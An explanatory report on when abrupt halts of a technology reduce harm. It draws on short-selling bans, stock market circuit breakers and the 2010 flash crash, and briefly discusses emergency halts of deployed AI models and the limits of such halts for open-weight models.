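# When abrupt bans of a technology work: evidence from finance and from emergency AI halts

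## What counts as an abrupt halt, and what it means for one to work

An abrupt halt is a sudden stop to the use or supply of a technology. Most of the well-documented cases come from finance, where authorities have suddenly banned a trading practice, closed every bank in a country for days, and suspended trading in a metal after its price spiked. Since 2023, governments and companies have similarly halted AI systems already in use. Some halts reduce harm and others mostly move it elsewhere, but judging which occurred depends largely on which effects one counts.

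### Kinds of halt

A ban is a legal prohibition on using or supplying something, with or without an end date. The UK, for instance, has prohibited shops from selling single-use vapes since 1 June 2025. A suspension is a halt intended to be temporary. In March 2021, much of Europe stopped giving the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for about a week while regulators looked into a rare clotting disorder. A company makes a withdrawal when it removes its own product. The maker of the painkiller OxyContin withdrew the original pill in August 2010 and replaced it with one that was harder to abuse.

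An automatic stop takes effect without anyone having to decide at the time. A household circuit breaker cuts the current when it exceeds a set level, and stock exchanges use the same name for rules that stop trading when prices move by a set amount. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with AI models, pointed out that emergency shutdowns are common in nuclear plants and lifts.

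Stops are sometimes automated because people hesitate. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. But stopping an escalator for no reason can also injure the people on it. An automatic rule guards against hesitation, but a badly chosen threshold will cause more needless stops.

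Real halts often belong to more than one kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008) banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back cheaper) of financial shares. The order had an expiry date, so the ban was also a suspension. The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from the AI model Claude Fable 5 led to the model's withdrawal for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

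A halt is abrupt if it takes effect before the people affected can prepare. The UK ban on disposable vapes was not abrupt, because the government announced it in January 2024 (Carr, Alattar and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the potential consequences of the disposable vape ban in the UK*), which gave shops and users well over a year to prepare. The vape ban and bans on plastic bags are still useful cases because researchers measured what people did next, and people can switch to a substitute whether a ban is announced overnight or a year ahead.

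### Less harm, not less use

*Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) argues that drug policy should minimise the total harm from producing, distributing and consuming drugs and from the controls themselves. By that standard, a fall in use, which is the easiest measure of a halt, is the wrong test, because use and harm can move in opposite directions. The paper cites an American household survey that showed striking declines in the number of people who reported using cocaine, while emergency-room mentions of the drug rose dramatically. Both trends can be real because fewer than 4% of past-year users in 1991 reported seeking emergency help, so a small group of heavy users can get into more trouble while a much larger group of casual users shrinks.

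The National Academies use a formula from MacCoun and Reuter in which total harm is the harm of each use, times the intensity of use per user, times the number of users. A halt usually reduces the number of users. It may leave the other two factors unchanged, or raise them if the remaining users turn to something more dangerous.

The vape ban shows a milder version of the same gap. Britain banned single-use vapes partly because of the waste, and their lithium batteries start fires in bin lorries. Purchases fell from 7.3 million a week in 2024 to 2.2 million, a drop of 69%, according to Material Focus' *6m vapes and pods are thrown away every week* (2026). But the number of vapes and pods that people threw away fell by only 23%, from 8.2 million a week to 6.3 million. Buyers had moved to rechargeable vapes and refill pods, and many of those went in the bin too. (The figures come from an online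 survey of 1,000 vape buyers, scaled up to the population, so the gap between the percentages matters more than the exact millions.)

### The accounting

A halt works, then, if it leaves less total harm than there would have been without it, after paying for its own side effects. Written out:

*Net benefit = harm removed with the activity that stops − harm from displaced activity − harm from an anticipatory rush − lawful benefits lost − credibility cost.*

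Displacement is the move of halted activity to a lawful or unregulated substitute. An anticipatory rush is extra activity by people who expect the halt and act before it takes effect. The lawful benefits are the harmless or useful things people were doing with the halted technology. Credibility cost is the loss of trust or future compliance that the halt causes for whoever ordered it. Evasion is continued use of the halted technology itself in breach of the halt. It has no line of its own because it already reduces the first term, since the harm from that use continues.

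An invented example shows how easily a halt's net benefit can become a net harm. Suppose a halt removes 80 units of harmful use, each causing one unit of harm. Fifty of them move to a substitute that is 80% as harmful, which adds back 40 units of harm. Subtracting another 5 for the rush, 25 for lost lawful use and 5 for lost credibility leaves a net benefit of 5. If the substitute is just as harmful as the original, displacement adds back 50 and the halt does more harm than good. The last column of the table shows the case where the substitute is the milder one but evaders continue 10 of the 80 units.

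| Invented figures | Substitute 80% as harmful | Substitute fully as harmful | 80% as harmful, with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Displaced activity | −40 | −50 | −40 |
| Anticipatory rush | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Lawful benefits lost | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Credibility cost | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Net benefit** | **5** | **−5** | **−5** |

With no evasion, a halt breaks even when the substitute is 90% as harmful as the original. Use of the halted technology falls by 80 units in both of the first two columns, so someone who looked only at that would call both halts a success.

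Nobody can fill in such a table exactly for a real halt. Caulkins and Reuter doubted that it was possible even in principle, since battered children and burglaries have no common unit. They also noted that people disagree about whether drug users' pleasure should count as a benefit. A milder version of that dispute applies to lawful users of a halted product. The table is therefore mostly useful for checking which terms somebody has measured and how large the unmeasured ones would have to be to change the verdict.

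### Where the activity goes

Displacement varies widely. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, found that Californian bans eliminated 40 million pounds of plastic carrier bags but raised purchases of bin bags by 12 million pounds, offsetting about 30% of the reduction. Households that had reused carrier bags as bin liners now had to buy liners. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found that shops got round another bag ban by giving away thicker plastic bags, which the ban did not cover. When a small tax on all disposable bags replaced that ban, bag use fell a lot. The LGA, which represents councils in England and Wales, similarly wants the government to close a loophole that keeps rechargeable vapes entering the waste system.

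Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that opioid consumption stopped rising in the month the reformulated pill arrived, and that heroin deaths began climbing the month after. Heroin deaths grew more in areas where people already had more access to heroin and opioids, as one would expect if users were switching. Combined heroin and opioid deaths did not fall, because each opioid death that the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. In the invented example's terms, displacement to heroin cancels the whole first term, even before counting the other downsides.

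A substitute can also be more harmful per use than what it replaces. The charity Action on Smoking and Health's *Disposable vape use falls sharply during the first year of the ban* (2026) reports that, of 437 people surveyed who had mainly used disposables, 13% said the ban led them to smoke more and 70% said it had no effect on their smoking. These are self-reports, but smoking is so much more harmful than vaping that even a small shift could matter a lot.

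Evasion is harder to see. Staffordshire County Council's *Ban on disposable vapes has an impact* (2026) reports that trading standards officers in the English county seized over 18,000 illegal vapes in a year, though some may have been illegal for reasons other than being disposable, such as being oversized. Britons still say they buy 2.2 million single-use vapes each week, which would be large-scale evasion if accurate, but Material Focus suspects that some buyers are mistaking rechargeable vapes for disposable ones.

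The main argument for abruptness is that notice gives people time to rush. If depositors hear that a bank will close on Friday, they will queue on Thursday. But the UK government's *Single-use vapes banned from 1 June 2025* (2025) reported that the announcement alone had already moved retailers and consumers away from disposables. Vapers probably had less reason to rush because they could buy a different vape after the ban, whereas depositors who wait may lose access to their savings.

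### Trust after a halt

The evidence on credibility comes mostly from warnings, which resemble halts in that an authority disrupts people's lives over a danger that may not arrive. In a University of Washington experiment reported by PreventionWeb, false alarms made people less likely to comply with later weather warnings. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. A false alarm usually does not weaken the public's response to the next warning if people understand why it happened.

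*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found, across ten studies with 5,342 participants, that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. An official with the same worry would order too few halts, and a study of only the halts that took place would miss the resulting harm.

### Why halts are hard to evaluate

Researchers usually estimate a halt's effect with difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period, which removes any change common to both.

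The vaccine suspension of 2021 is a good example because critics had warned that it would wreck public confidence. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not. In the countries that paused, first-dose uptake of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52% lower and uptake of both doses was 1.49% lower, differences well within the range of chance. This is decent evidence against a collapse in confidence, but weaker evidence against a modest loss, because 28 countries is a small sample. People in the 9 countries also knew that their neighbours had paused, so a loss of trust across all of Europe would not show up in the comparison.

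*Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating policies, includes that last problem among several it lists. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Researchers also commonly assume that nobody changed behaviour in advance, which a rush violates, and that the policy in one place did not affect outcomes in another, which displacement across a border violates.

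A rush before a halt and a shift of activity across the border can both make the halt look more effective than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm falls from 100 to 70 where the halt applies and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, so the estimated reduction is 20. If a rush had raised the "before" figure to 105, the estimate would have been 25. It would also have been 25 if users had moved their activity across the border and kept harm there at 95. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that, in general, anticipation biases the estimate by exactly its effect on the earlier figure. A careless study therefore adds the harm from a rush to the halt's estimated benefit, when that harm should be subtracted.

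The effects of halts are also hard to judge because governments impose them in crises, when conditions are at their worst and often improve anyway. Governments also tend to take several measures at once. The SEC's chairman, for example, presented the 2008 short-selling ban as part of a "comprehensive set of steps" by the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and Congress. If measures overlap completely in time, data on dates alone cannot separate their effects, as *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence* explains for pandemic policies. That study separated them by using differences in how strict each measure was. This method doesn't work for a halt that is simply on or off, and a halt that covers everybody leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

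### What finance can and cannot teach about AI

Finance has the best records of any field in which halts are common. Halt orders carry dates and often times, and exchanges log prices and volumes by the second or finer. US records improved after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC needed months to reconstruct what had happened, according to the *CAT Fact Sheet* (2025) from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* describes the system that followed, which collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and options. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* requires timestamps to the millisecond or finer and a code for each account holder, so a regulator can follow a trader from a halted market into another.

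Nothing like this exists for AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their main models after release and with what effect. Without those figures, an outsider can only guess how much harm or lawful use a halt prevented.

AI also differs from listed shares in how easily an authority can stop its use. Trade in a listed share passes through a few exchanges and brokers. These are chokepoints, meaning operators that most use must pass through and where an authority can stop it. Some AI models have chokepoints too, because they run only on their maker's servers. An open-weight model does not, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and its maker cannot recall the copies. Built-in safeguards cannot replace a chokepoint, because bad actors can disable them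 by retraining the model on harmful examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A low rate of evasion on a stock exchange is therefore a poor guide to evasion of an AI ban.

The AI halts on record are also an unusual sample. Perez used two language models to classify incidents in a database of AI incidents, and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The systems that were stopped may have been the easy ones to stop. The AI harms that worry governments most are rare and very large, so a successful halt might leave nothing to measure except the losses it caused.

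## Short-selling bans in 2008, 2020 and 2023 to 2025

Economists have studied short-selling bans more closely than almost any other halt in finance, largely because many bans covered some stocks but not similar ones. Most studies find that the bans made shares more expensive to trade and did not hold up their prices. There is less evidence on regulators' main worry, that falling share prices might bring down banks.

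### How a short sale works, and why regulators stop it

A short seller who sells a borrowed share at $100 makes $20, less fees, if they buy it back at $80, and loses $30 if they have to buy it back at $130. In a naked short sale, the seller doesn't borrow the share in time to deliver it to the buyer. Short sellers make money by finding overpriced companies, so most financial economists think short selling makes prices more accurate.

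Short sellers also make it easier for other people to trade. A dealer might offer to buy a share at $9.95 and sell it at $10.05. The 10-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, which here is 1% of the price, or 100 basis points. Wide spreads make shares costly to trade. If fewer traders can sell short, fewer compete to supply shares to buyers, and the spread may widen.

The case for a ban starts from the fragility of banks. A bank makes long-term loans with money that its depositors and lenders can often withdraw quickly. If its share price collapses, they may take that as a sign of trouble and pull their money out. The bank then has to sell assets cheaply to pay them, and even a sound bank can fail this way.

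Goldstein and Guembel, in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008), showed how a trader could profit by deliberately setting off such a spiral, known as a bear raid. The trader knows nothing bad about the company but sells its shares short. The price falls because nobody else can tell whether the seller knows something. The company's managers take the low price as bad news and cancel a worthwhile investment, so the company really does lose value, and the trader buys the shares back cheaply. The trick doesn't work in reverse, because a trader who buys shares to push the price up can lead the company into a bad investment, which lowers the value of those shares. This asymmetry is a reason to restrict short selling without restricting buying.

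Banks are especially vulnerable to short sellers because they must meet capital requirements. Brunnermeier and Oehmke argued in *Predatory Short Selling* (2008) that aggressive shorting can push a weak bank into breaching those requirements, forcing it to sell long-term investments at fire-sale prices. There is also some evidence that shorting can worsen a groundless fall. Shkilko, Van Ness and Van Ness studied days on which a share price plunged and recovered without any news, and found that short selling substantially deepened the plunge.

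### The American ban of September 2008

The SEC banned short sales of 797 financial stocks after the market closed on Thursday 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The order was hasty and took effect immediately. Its text referred to 799 stocks instead of 797, and over the following days the exchanges added financial companies that the SEC had overlooked and industrial companies with large finance arms, such as General Motors and General Electric. The lists eventually held nearly 1,000 stocks.

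In 2008 the SEC exempted registered market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, from its short-selling ban. This avoided a mistake the New York Stock Exchange had made in September 1931, when it banned all short sales, including those by market makers. Buyers realised that hardly anyone could sell short against them, and drove prices up.

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) is the best study of the ban. They paired 727 banned stocks with 727 stocks that were never on the list, choosing the closest match in company size and trading volume on the same exchange. Either both stocks in a pair had traded options or neither did. They then compared the pairs from August to October 2008 using difference-in-differences. The averages below are for the 665 sample stocks on the SEC's original list.

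| | Before the ban | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sales, % of trading: banned stocks | 21.4 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| Short sales, % of trading: matched stocks | 18.4 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Spread, % of price: banned stocks | 2.78 | 4.26 | 4.27 |
| Spread, % of price: matched stocks | 2.56 | 3.62 | 4.14 |
| Daily price range, % of price: banned stocks | 5.1 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Daily price range, % of price: matched stocks | 5.5 | 9.3 | 11.6 |

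The gap in spreads between the banned stocks and the matched stocks was 0.22 percentage points before the ban, 0.64 during it and 0.13 afterwards. It narrowed after the ban because spreads on the matched stocks kept widening as the crisis went on, while spreads on the banned stocks stayed just as wide as before. Looking only at the banned stocks could therefore hide the ban's effect. With further adjustments, Boehmer and colleagues estimate that the ban widened spreads by 0.35 percentage points on average.

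The ban's effects differed greatly by company size. In the largest quarter of banned stocks, shorting fell by about 77%, from 28.2% of trading to 6.6%. Buying and then selling $10,000 of these shares cost about $76 during the ban, against $29 at other times. For the matched stocks, the cost rose only from $23 to $30. Shorting and spreads changed little in the smallest quarter of banned stocks.

Spreads widened even though market makers were exempt, probably because many fast, automated trading firms were acting as market makers without being registered as such. These firms usually stood ready to sell shares they didn't own, and the ban stopped them. They concentrate on large stocks, which is where the damage was. The damage was smaller for large stocks that were already hard to borrow, as one would expect if the loss of short sellers was the cause.

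The evidence on volatility is weaker. Daily price ranges were 1.44 percentage points wider during the ban, mostly among larger stocks, but they did not narrow as soon as it ended. Boehmer and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the increase, since many other things could have moved bank shares that autumn.

### Did the ban hold up prices?

On 19 September, the ban's first day, the banned stocks rose by 6.68% and the matched stocks by 3.48%. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson announced a bank rescue the same day, so the larger rise in the banned stocks doesn't show that the ban worked. The rescue, later known as the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), was a plan to buy the banks' bad assets, which would have raised bank shares with or without a ban.

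If the ban had raised prices only by keeping pessimists out of the market, prices should have fallen back when the pessimists returned on 9 October. Instead, the banned stocks went on to beat the matched ones by about 30% by the end of the year. Boehmer and colleagues think this gain, a little over $1 trillion, is a reasonable estimate of what government support was worth to shareholders. It is not far from TARP's initial $700 billion once one allows for implied guarantees.

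The 62 stocks in the sample that joined the list later offer a cleaner test, because most had little to gain from a bank rescue. These stocks, which included General Electric, General Motors and IBM, beat their matches by only 0.37% on 19 September, got no lift when they joined the list, and did worse than their matches throughout the ban. Some of this may be because asking for protection made a company look weak. Few of these companies were banks, so the test is better evidence on whether a ban lifts share prices in general than on whether it can stop a run on a bank.

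### Displacement into options

An investor who cannot sell short can buy a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price, which gains value when the share price falls. The dealer who sells the put usually offsets the risk by shorting the share. Because the SEC had exempted these dealers from the ban, short selling could have continued through them almost unchanged.

The SEC saw the problem and amended its order three days after issuing it, barring market makers from selling short if they knew that the customer was building up a bet against a banned stock. Boehmer and colleagues point out that this mostly gave market makers a good reason not to find out whether a customer was doing so.

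Surprisingly little shorting moved into options. Market makers did all the lawful shorting that remained, which made up 6.6% of trading in large stocks. Some of it served ordinary buyers, so that figure is an upper limit on the shorting that investors moved into derivatives and dealers hedged by shorting the shares. Battalio and Schultz (2011) found that option trading, relative to share trading, stayed similar for banned and unbanned stocks. Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012) found that option trading in banned stocks fell compared with unbanned ones and became more expensive. Dealers charge more for a put when they are unsure whether they can hedge it, so the ban also made options a worse substitute for shorting.

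Some short selling may have moved to other stocks. Short sales made up 30.4% of trading in the matched stocks on 19 September, up from an average of 18.4% before the ban. Traders may have been switching to stocks they could still short, or hurrying to short them before the SEC extended the list. Many options and futures also expired that day, which alone could explain the jump.

### The same experiment in 30 countries

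Most of the world's stock market regulators restricted short selling during the 2008 financial crisis, on different dates and with different rules. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, used this variation to compare 16,491 stocks in 30 countries between January 2008 and June 2009. Many of the countries had no bank rescue at the time of their ban, so the comparison avoids the main problem with the American price evidence, which is that the ban there coincided with a bank rescue.

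Beber and Pagano estimate that a ban on naked short sales widened spreads by 1.28 percentage points and a ban on all short sales by 1.98, when the average spread was about 4%. These figures are probably too high, since countries imposed bans when trading conditions were getting worse everywhere. Beber and Pagano therefore also estimated the effect in just the 12 countries that banned shorting only for financial stocks, controlling for daily changes common to all stocks. The estimates fell to 0.23 and 0.46 points. Narrowing the comparison to matched stocks in the 50 days either side of a ban roughly doubled these lower estimates. It is well established that bans widen spreads, but the size of the effect depends a lot on the method.

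Regulators might also have banned shorting because they expected liquidity to fall. To account for this, Beber and Pagano predicted each country's ban from earlier measures of stress in its financial sector, then estimated the effect of the predicted bans. They still found that spreads widened by 0.31 points.

In the international data, spreads widened three to four times as much for stocks without traded options as for stocks with them, even though few investors in the United States moved to options. The damage was also worst for small companies, the opposite of the American result. But the samples are very different. Japan and South Korea, which restricted shorting of every stock for more than seven months, account for 62% of the ban days in the international data, and the United States accounts for only 1%.

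Outside the United States, the bans did not detectably support share prices. In the matched comparison, stocks under a ban on naked short-selling did somewhat worse than exempt ones. Bad news also took longer to show up in prices, though a regulator who thinks the market is panicking might count that as a benefit.

One milder rule did better. Where short sellers had to disclose their positions, spreads were about 0.65 points narrower.

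### Did the bans make banks safer?

A regulator could fairly object that spreads and average returns are the wrong measures, because preventing one large bank from failing would easily outweigh three weeks of higher trading costs. The SEC also tied the ban to the rescue, setting it to end three business days after TARP became law or on 17 October, whichever came first. President Bush signed the law on 3 October and the ban ended on 8 October. Seen this way, the ban was designed to give Congress time to act, which is partly why nobody can separate its effect from the rescue's.

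Beber, Fabbri, Pagano and Simonelli tested the bank-safety argument in *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (2021), using the bans of 2008 and those of the euro-area debt crisis in 2011. Banks under a ban had larger increases in their estimated probability of default than other banks, and their shares became more volatile. The increases were largest for the most vulnerable banks, which the bans were supposed to protect.

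Regulators may protect the banks that are already in the most trouble, so the study matches banks of similar size and risk. For 2011, it also uses how inclined each regulator had been to ban short-selling in 2008, assuming that this had little to do with the health of its banks three years later. These methods make it hard to argue that the bans made the protected banks noticeably safer than the rest. They cannot rule out that a ban calmed the whole system, since that would have helped the unprotected banks too.

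When SEC chairman Christopher Cox announced the American ban on 19 September 2008, he said it "will restore equilibrium to markets". On 31 December he told Reuters that, knowing what it knew by then, the commission would not do it again, because the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. He told the *Washington Post* that month that he had acted reluctantly, under pressure from Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who feared that banks would fail if the SEC didn't act at once. The evidence gives little reason to think that a short-selling ban was the remedy, even if they were right to be afraid.

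### Europe in 2020

Despite Cox's regret, regulators in Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned new short positions when share prices collapsed at the start of the pandemic in March 2020. The bans lasted until 18 May. Germany and the Netherlands did not impose bans. The European bans were stricter than the American one in that they also covered bets placed through derivatives, with some exceptions for products that track an index.

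Siciliano and Ventoruzzo found in *Banning Cassandra from the Market?* (2020) that banned stocks were harder to trade than unbanned ones and had lower returns after adjusting for wider market movements. The lower returns are weak evidence against the bans, because the pandemic hit Italy and Spain early and hard, and their shares might have lagged anyway. The loss of liquidity is stronger evidence because it also happened in 2008. Extending the bans to derivatives does not seem to have made the policy work better.

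### South Korea, 2023 to 2025

South Korea's government announced on Sunday 5 November 2023 that short selling of all listed stocks would stop the next morning. The market had not crashed this time. Regulators had caught foreign banks making naked short sales, which are illegal in South Korea, and small investors had long complained that shorting favoured big institutions. The ban was the country's fourth market-wide ban since 2008.

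South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, rose by more than 5% on the first day of the ban and lost over 2% on the second. The ban was due to end in June 2024, but the government extended it to the end of March 2025 while the stock exchange built a system to detect naked short sales. This gave the ban a restart condition, a stated test that must be met before a halted activity may resume. The condition at least matched the reason for the ban, since the new system addressed the illegal trades that had led to it.

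When shorting resumed on 31 March 2025, the KOSPI fell by about 3%. This is weak evidence that the ban had been propping up prices, because investors were also bracing for new American tariffs, and the main indices of Japan and Taiwan fell by about 4% the same day without any such rule change. The KOSPI later rose a great deal. Even its ten-month low of 4,869.96 in November 2026 (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures*) was nearly twice its level on the day shorting returned. Much of that rise came from a boom in chip stocks, so it shows little about the effect of shorting, except that shorting didn't prevent the boom. A better estimate is hard to make because the ban covered every Korean stock, leaving none for comparison.

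The damage to credibility is easier to see. MSCI, whose indices guide many international funds, lowered its rating of South Korea's short-selling rules in June 2024, when the country wanted MSCI to reclassify it as a developed market. *Korea's surprise short selling ban still haunts foreign investors* (Choi, 2026) reports that twenty months after shorting resumed, foreign investors were growing wary of another surprise ban as the market fell. Foreign brokerages were asking Korean securities firms whether regulators might abruptly bring back the ban, according to EconoTimes' summary of the story, *Korea Herald Reports Foreign Brokerages Asked About Possible South Korean Short-Selling Ban* (2026). If investors expect a ban whenever prices drop, some may sell early or stay away, which could make future falls worse.

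### New restrictions in November 2026

When AI-related shares fell in late 2026, regulators in Taiwan and South Korea again had to consider whether to ban short selling. By the end of November neither had imposed an outright ban, but Taiwan had tightened its rules three times in a month.

The first change took effect on 9 November and cut the daily limit on sales of borrowed shares from 30% of a stock's average trading volume to 3% (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Tightens Short-Selling Rules After Sharp Market Decline*, 2026). Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, rose by 4.94% that day. But officials had also just authorised a state fund to support the market if needed (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's Taiex Gains 4.94% After Fund Authorizes Possible Support*, 2026). The ban and the rescue had also overlapped in 2008.

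The gain didn't last. A second restriction followed on 19 November, and the index fell 6.23% the next day, completing its worst week in 35 years. *Taiwan Bans Short-Selling Below the Previous Close* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 21 November the regulator barred investors from shorting a stock below its previous closing price if it had fallen the day before, and made short sellers put up more collateral. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that the regulator's chairman, Peng Jin-long, later called the measures temporary but said it was hard to tell how long they would last. The measures therefore have no end date or restart condition.

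South Korea has so far not imposed a new ban, despite its history of bans and a one-day fall of 5.21% in the KOSPI on 20 November. The government checked short-selling volumes and outstanding positions and found nothing unusual, according to the Korean business daily Edaily (2026). It relied on other measures, such as lifting the daily limit on share buybacks for three months (The Korea Times, *Daily share buyback limit to be lifted for 3 months*, 2026). By 29 November regulators were leaning against a full ban, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported. They doubted that short sellers were the main cause of the fall and were concerned about foreign investors' access to the market and South Korea's reputation abroad.

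## Trading halts: the 2010 pause, China's 2016 circuit breaker and the 2022 nickel suspension

A trading halt stops everyone from trading, usually for minutes and sometimes for only seconds, whereas a short-selling ban stops one kind of trade for weeks or months. Traders have little time to find a substitute during such a short halt, so displacement matters less than it does for a ban. The anticipatory rush matters more, because traders can often predict a halt.

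### Why stock markets have circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Orders arrived faster than the exchanges could handle, and many investors couldn't tell what price they would get. A presidential commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady proposed halting the whole market in such conditions, and the exchanges adopted a circuit breaker the following year. One stated purpose, quoted in IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, was to give investors an "enhanced opportunity to assess information".

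Low prices normally attract buyers. But in a panic, buyers may stay away because they can't tell whether the price fell because of bad news they missed or because sellers are in a hurry. A pause gives them time to check the news, find cash and place orders, so sellers meet more buyers when trading resumes. But nobody can trade during the pause, including people who urgently need cash or want to reduce a risk.

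*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the first time the American circuit breaker halted trading, on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 pm the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Prices stabilised the next day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% because they were concerned that the old ones "might spark panic selling rather than stemming it", according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

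The current thresholds date from 2013 and are based on how far the S&P 500, a broader index, falls from its previous close. A halt covers all American stocks and the derivatives tied to them.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Each time, trading resumed after a 15-minute halt and the fall did not reach the 13% threshold. The rule was formally a trial until the SEC made it permanent in March 2022.

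### Five seconds in May 2010

The shortest of the well-known halts occurred on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract traded electronically on a CME Group exchange. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed that afternoon's events in a joint report that September.

Share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm the buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell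 that many.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. These firms soon wanted to get rid of their new contracts and sold them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster, even though the market hadn't yet absorbed its earlier sales. Other traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

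The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes after 2:41 p.m. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders made about half of all trades, over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

CME's system stopped matching orders at 2:45:28 under a rule called Stop Logic. The rule paused trading if the next trades would have triggered a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level) and carried the price beyond a permitted range. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a more recent rule that works in much the same way, pausing trades for a few seconds while orders can still change.

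When matching resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then climbed. The regulators' staff concluded that some of the selling pressure had eased during the pause and that more buyers had appeared. The mutual fund's trades support the conclusion about buyers. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell and the other 40,000 while it recovered, so the market could evidently absorb its sales once enough people were willing to buy.

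Still, this is a single event with no comparison case, and a price that had fallen so far so quickly might have recovered without the pause. The report also missed a possible contributor to the fall. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing huge sell orders that day that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

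The pause covered only futures. Many firms that traded individual shares had switched off their own computers when prices moved too far, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, with some paying a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled all these trades, using a cut-off they chose afterwards. The staff report warned that uncertainty over which trades will stand can make firms less willing to trade in a crisis.

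Winkelmann (2025) studied circuit breakers in E-mini futures more widely and found worse results. After news that set off a breaker, prices took longer to settle and tended to overshoot the level the news justified. The May 2010 pause may therefore have been unusually successful, perhaps because much of the fall came from automated trading and little from news.

### Pauses in single stocks

The SEC responded to the crash within weeks by extending halts to individual shares. Under the new rules, exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A later rule set a moving price band for each share and paused trading if the price stayed at the edge of the band.

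Single-stock pauses are easier to study than market-wide ones because there are many more of them. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order-book data and difference-in-differences to compare what happened after pauses with what happened after similar price moves in the years before the rule existed. During a pause, traders' orders helped to establish a better price. Afterwards, though, prices were more volatile, bid-ask spreads were wider and shares were harder to trade. Pauses did not calm the market, and traders behaved differently when they expected one.

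Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found nearly the opposite in Tokyo. The exchange sets its thresholds in yen, so the percentage move that triggers a pause differs between shares for reasons unrelated to their riskiness. A threshold of 30 yen, for example, is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of a 1,500-yen one. They used these differences to estimate the effect of a pause. Pauses reduced volatility and narrowed spreads because traders used the time to place orders against the direction of the move, such as offers to buy a plunging share at attractive prices.

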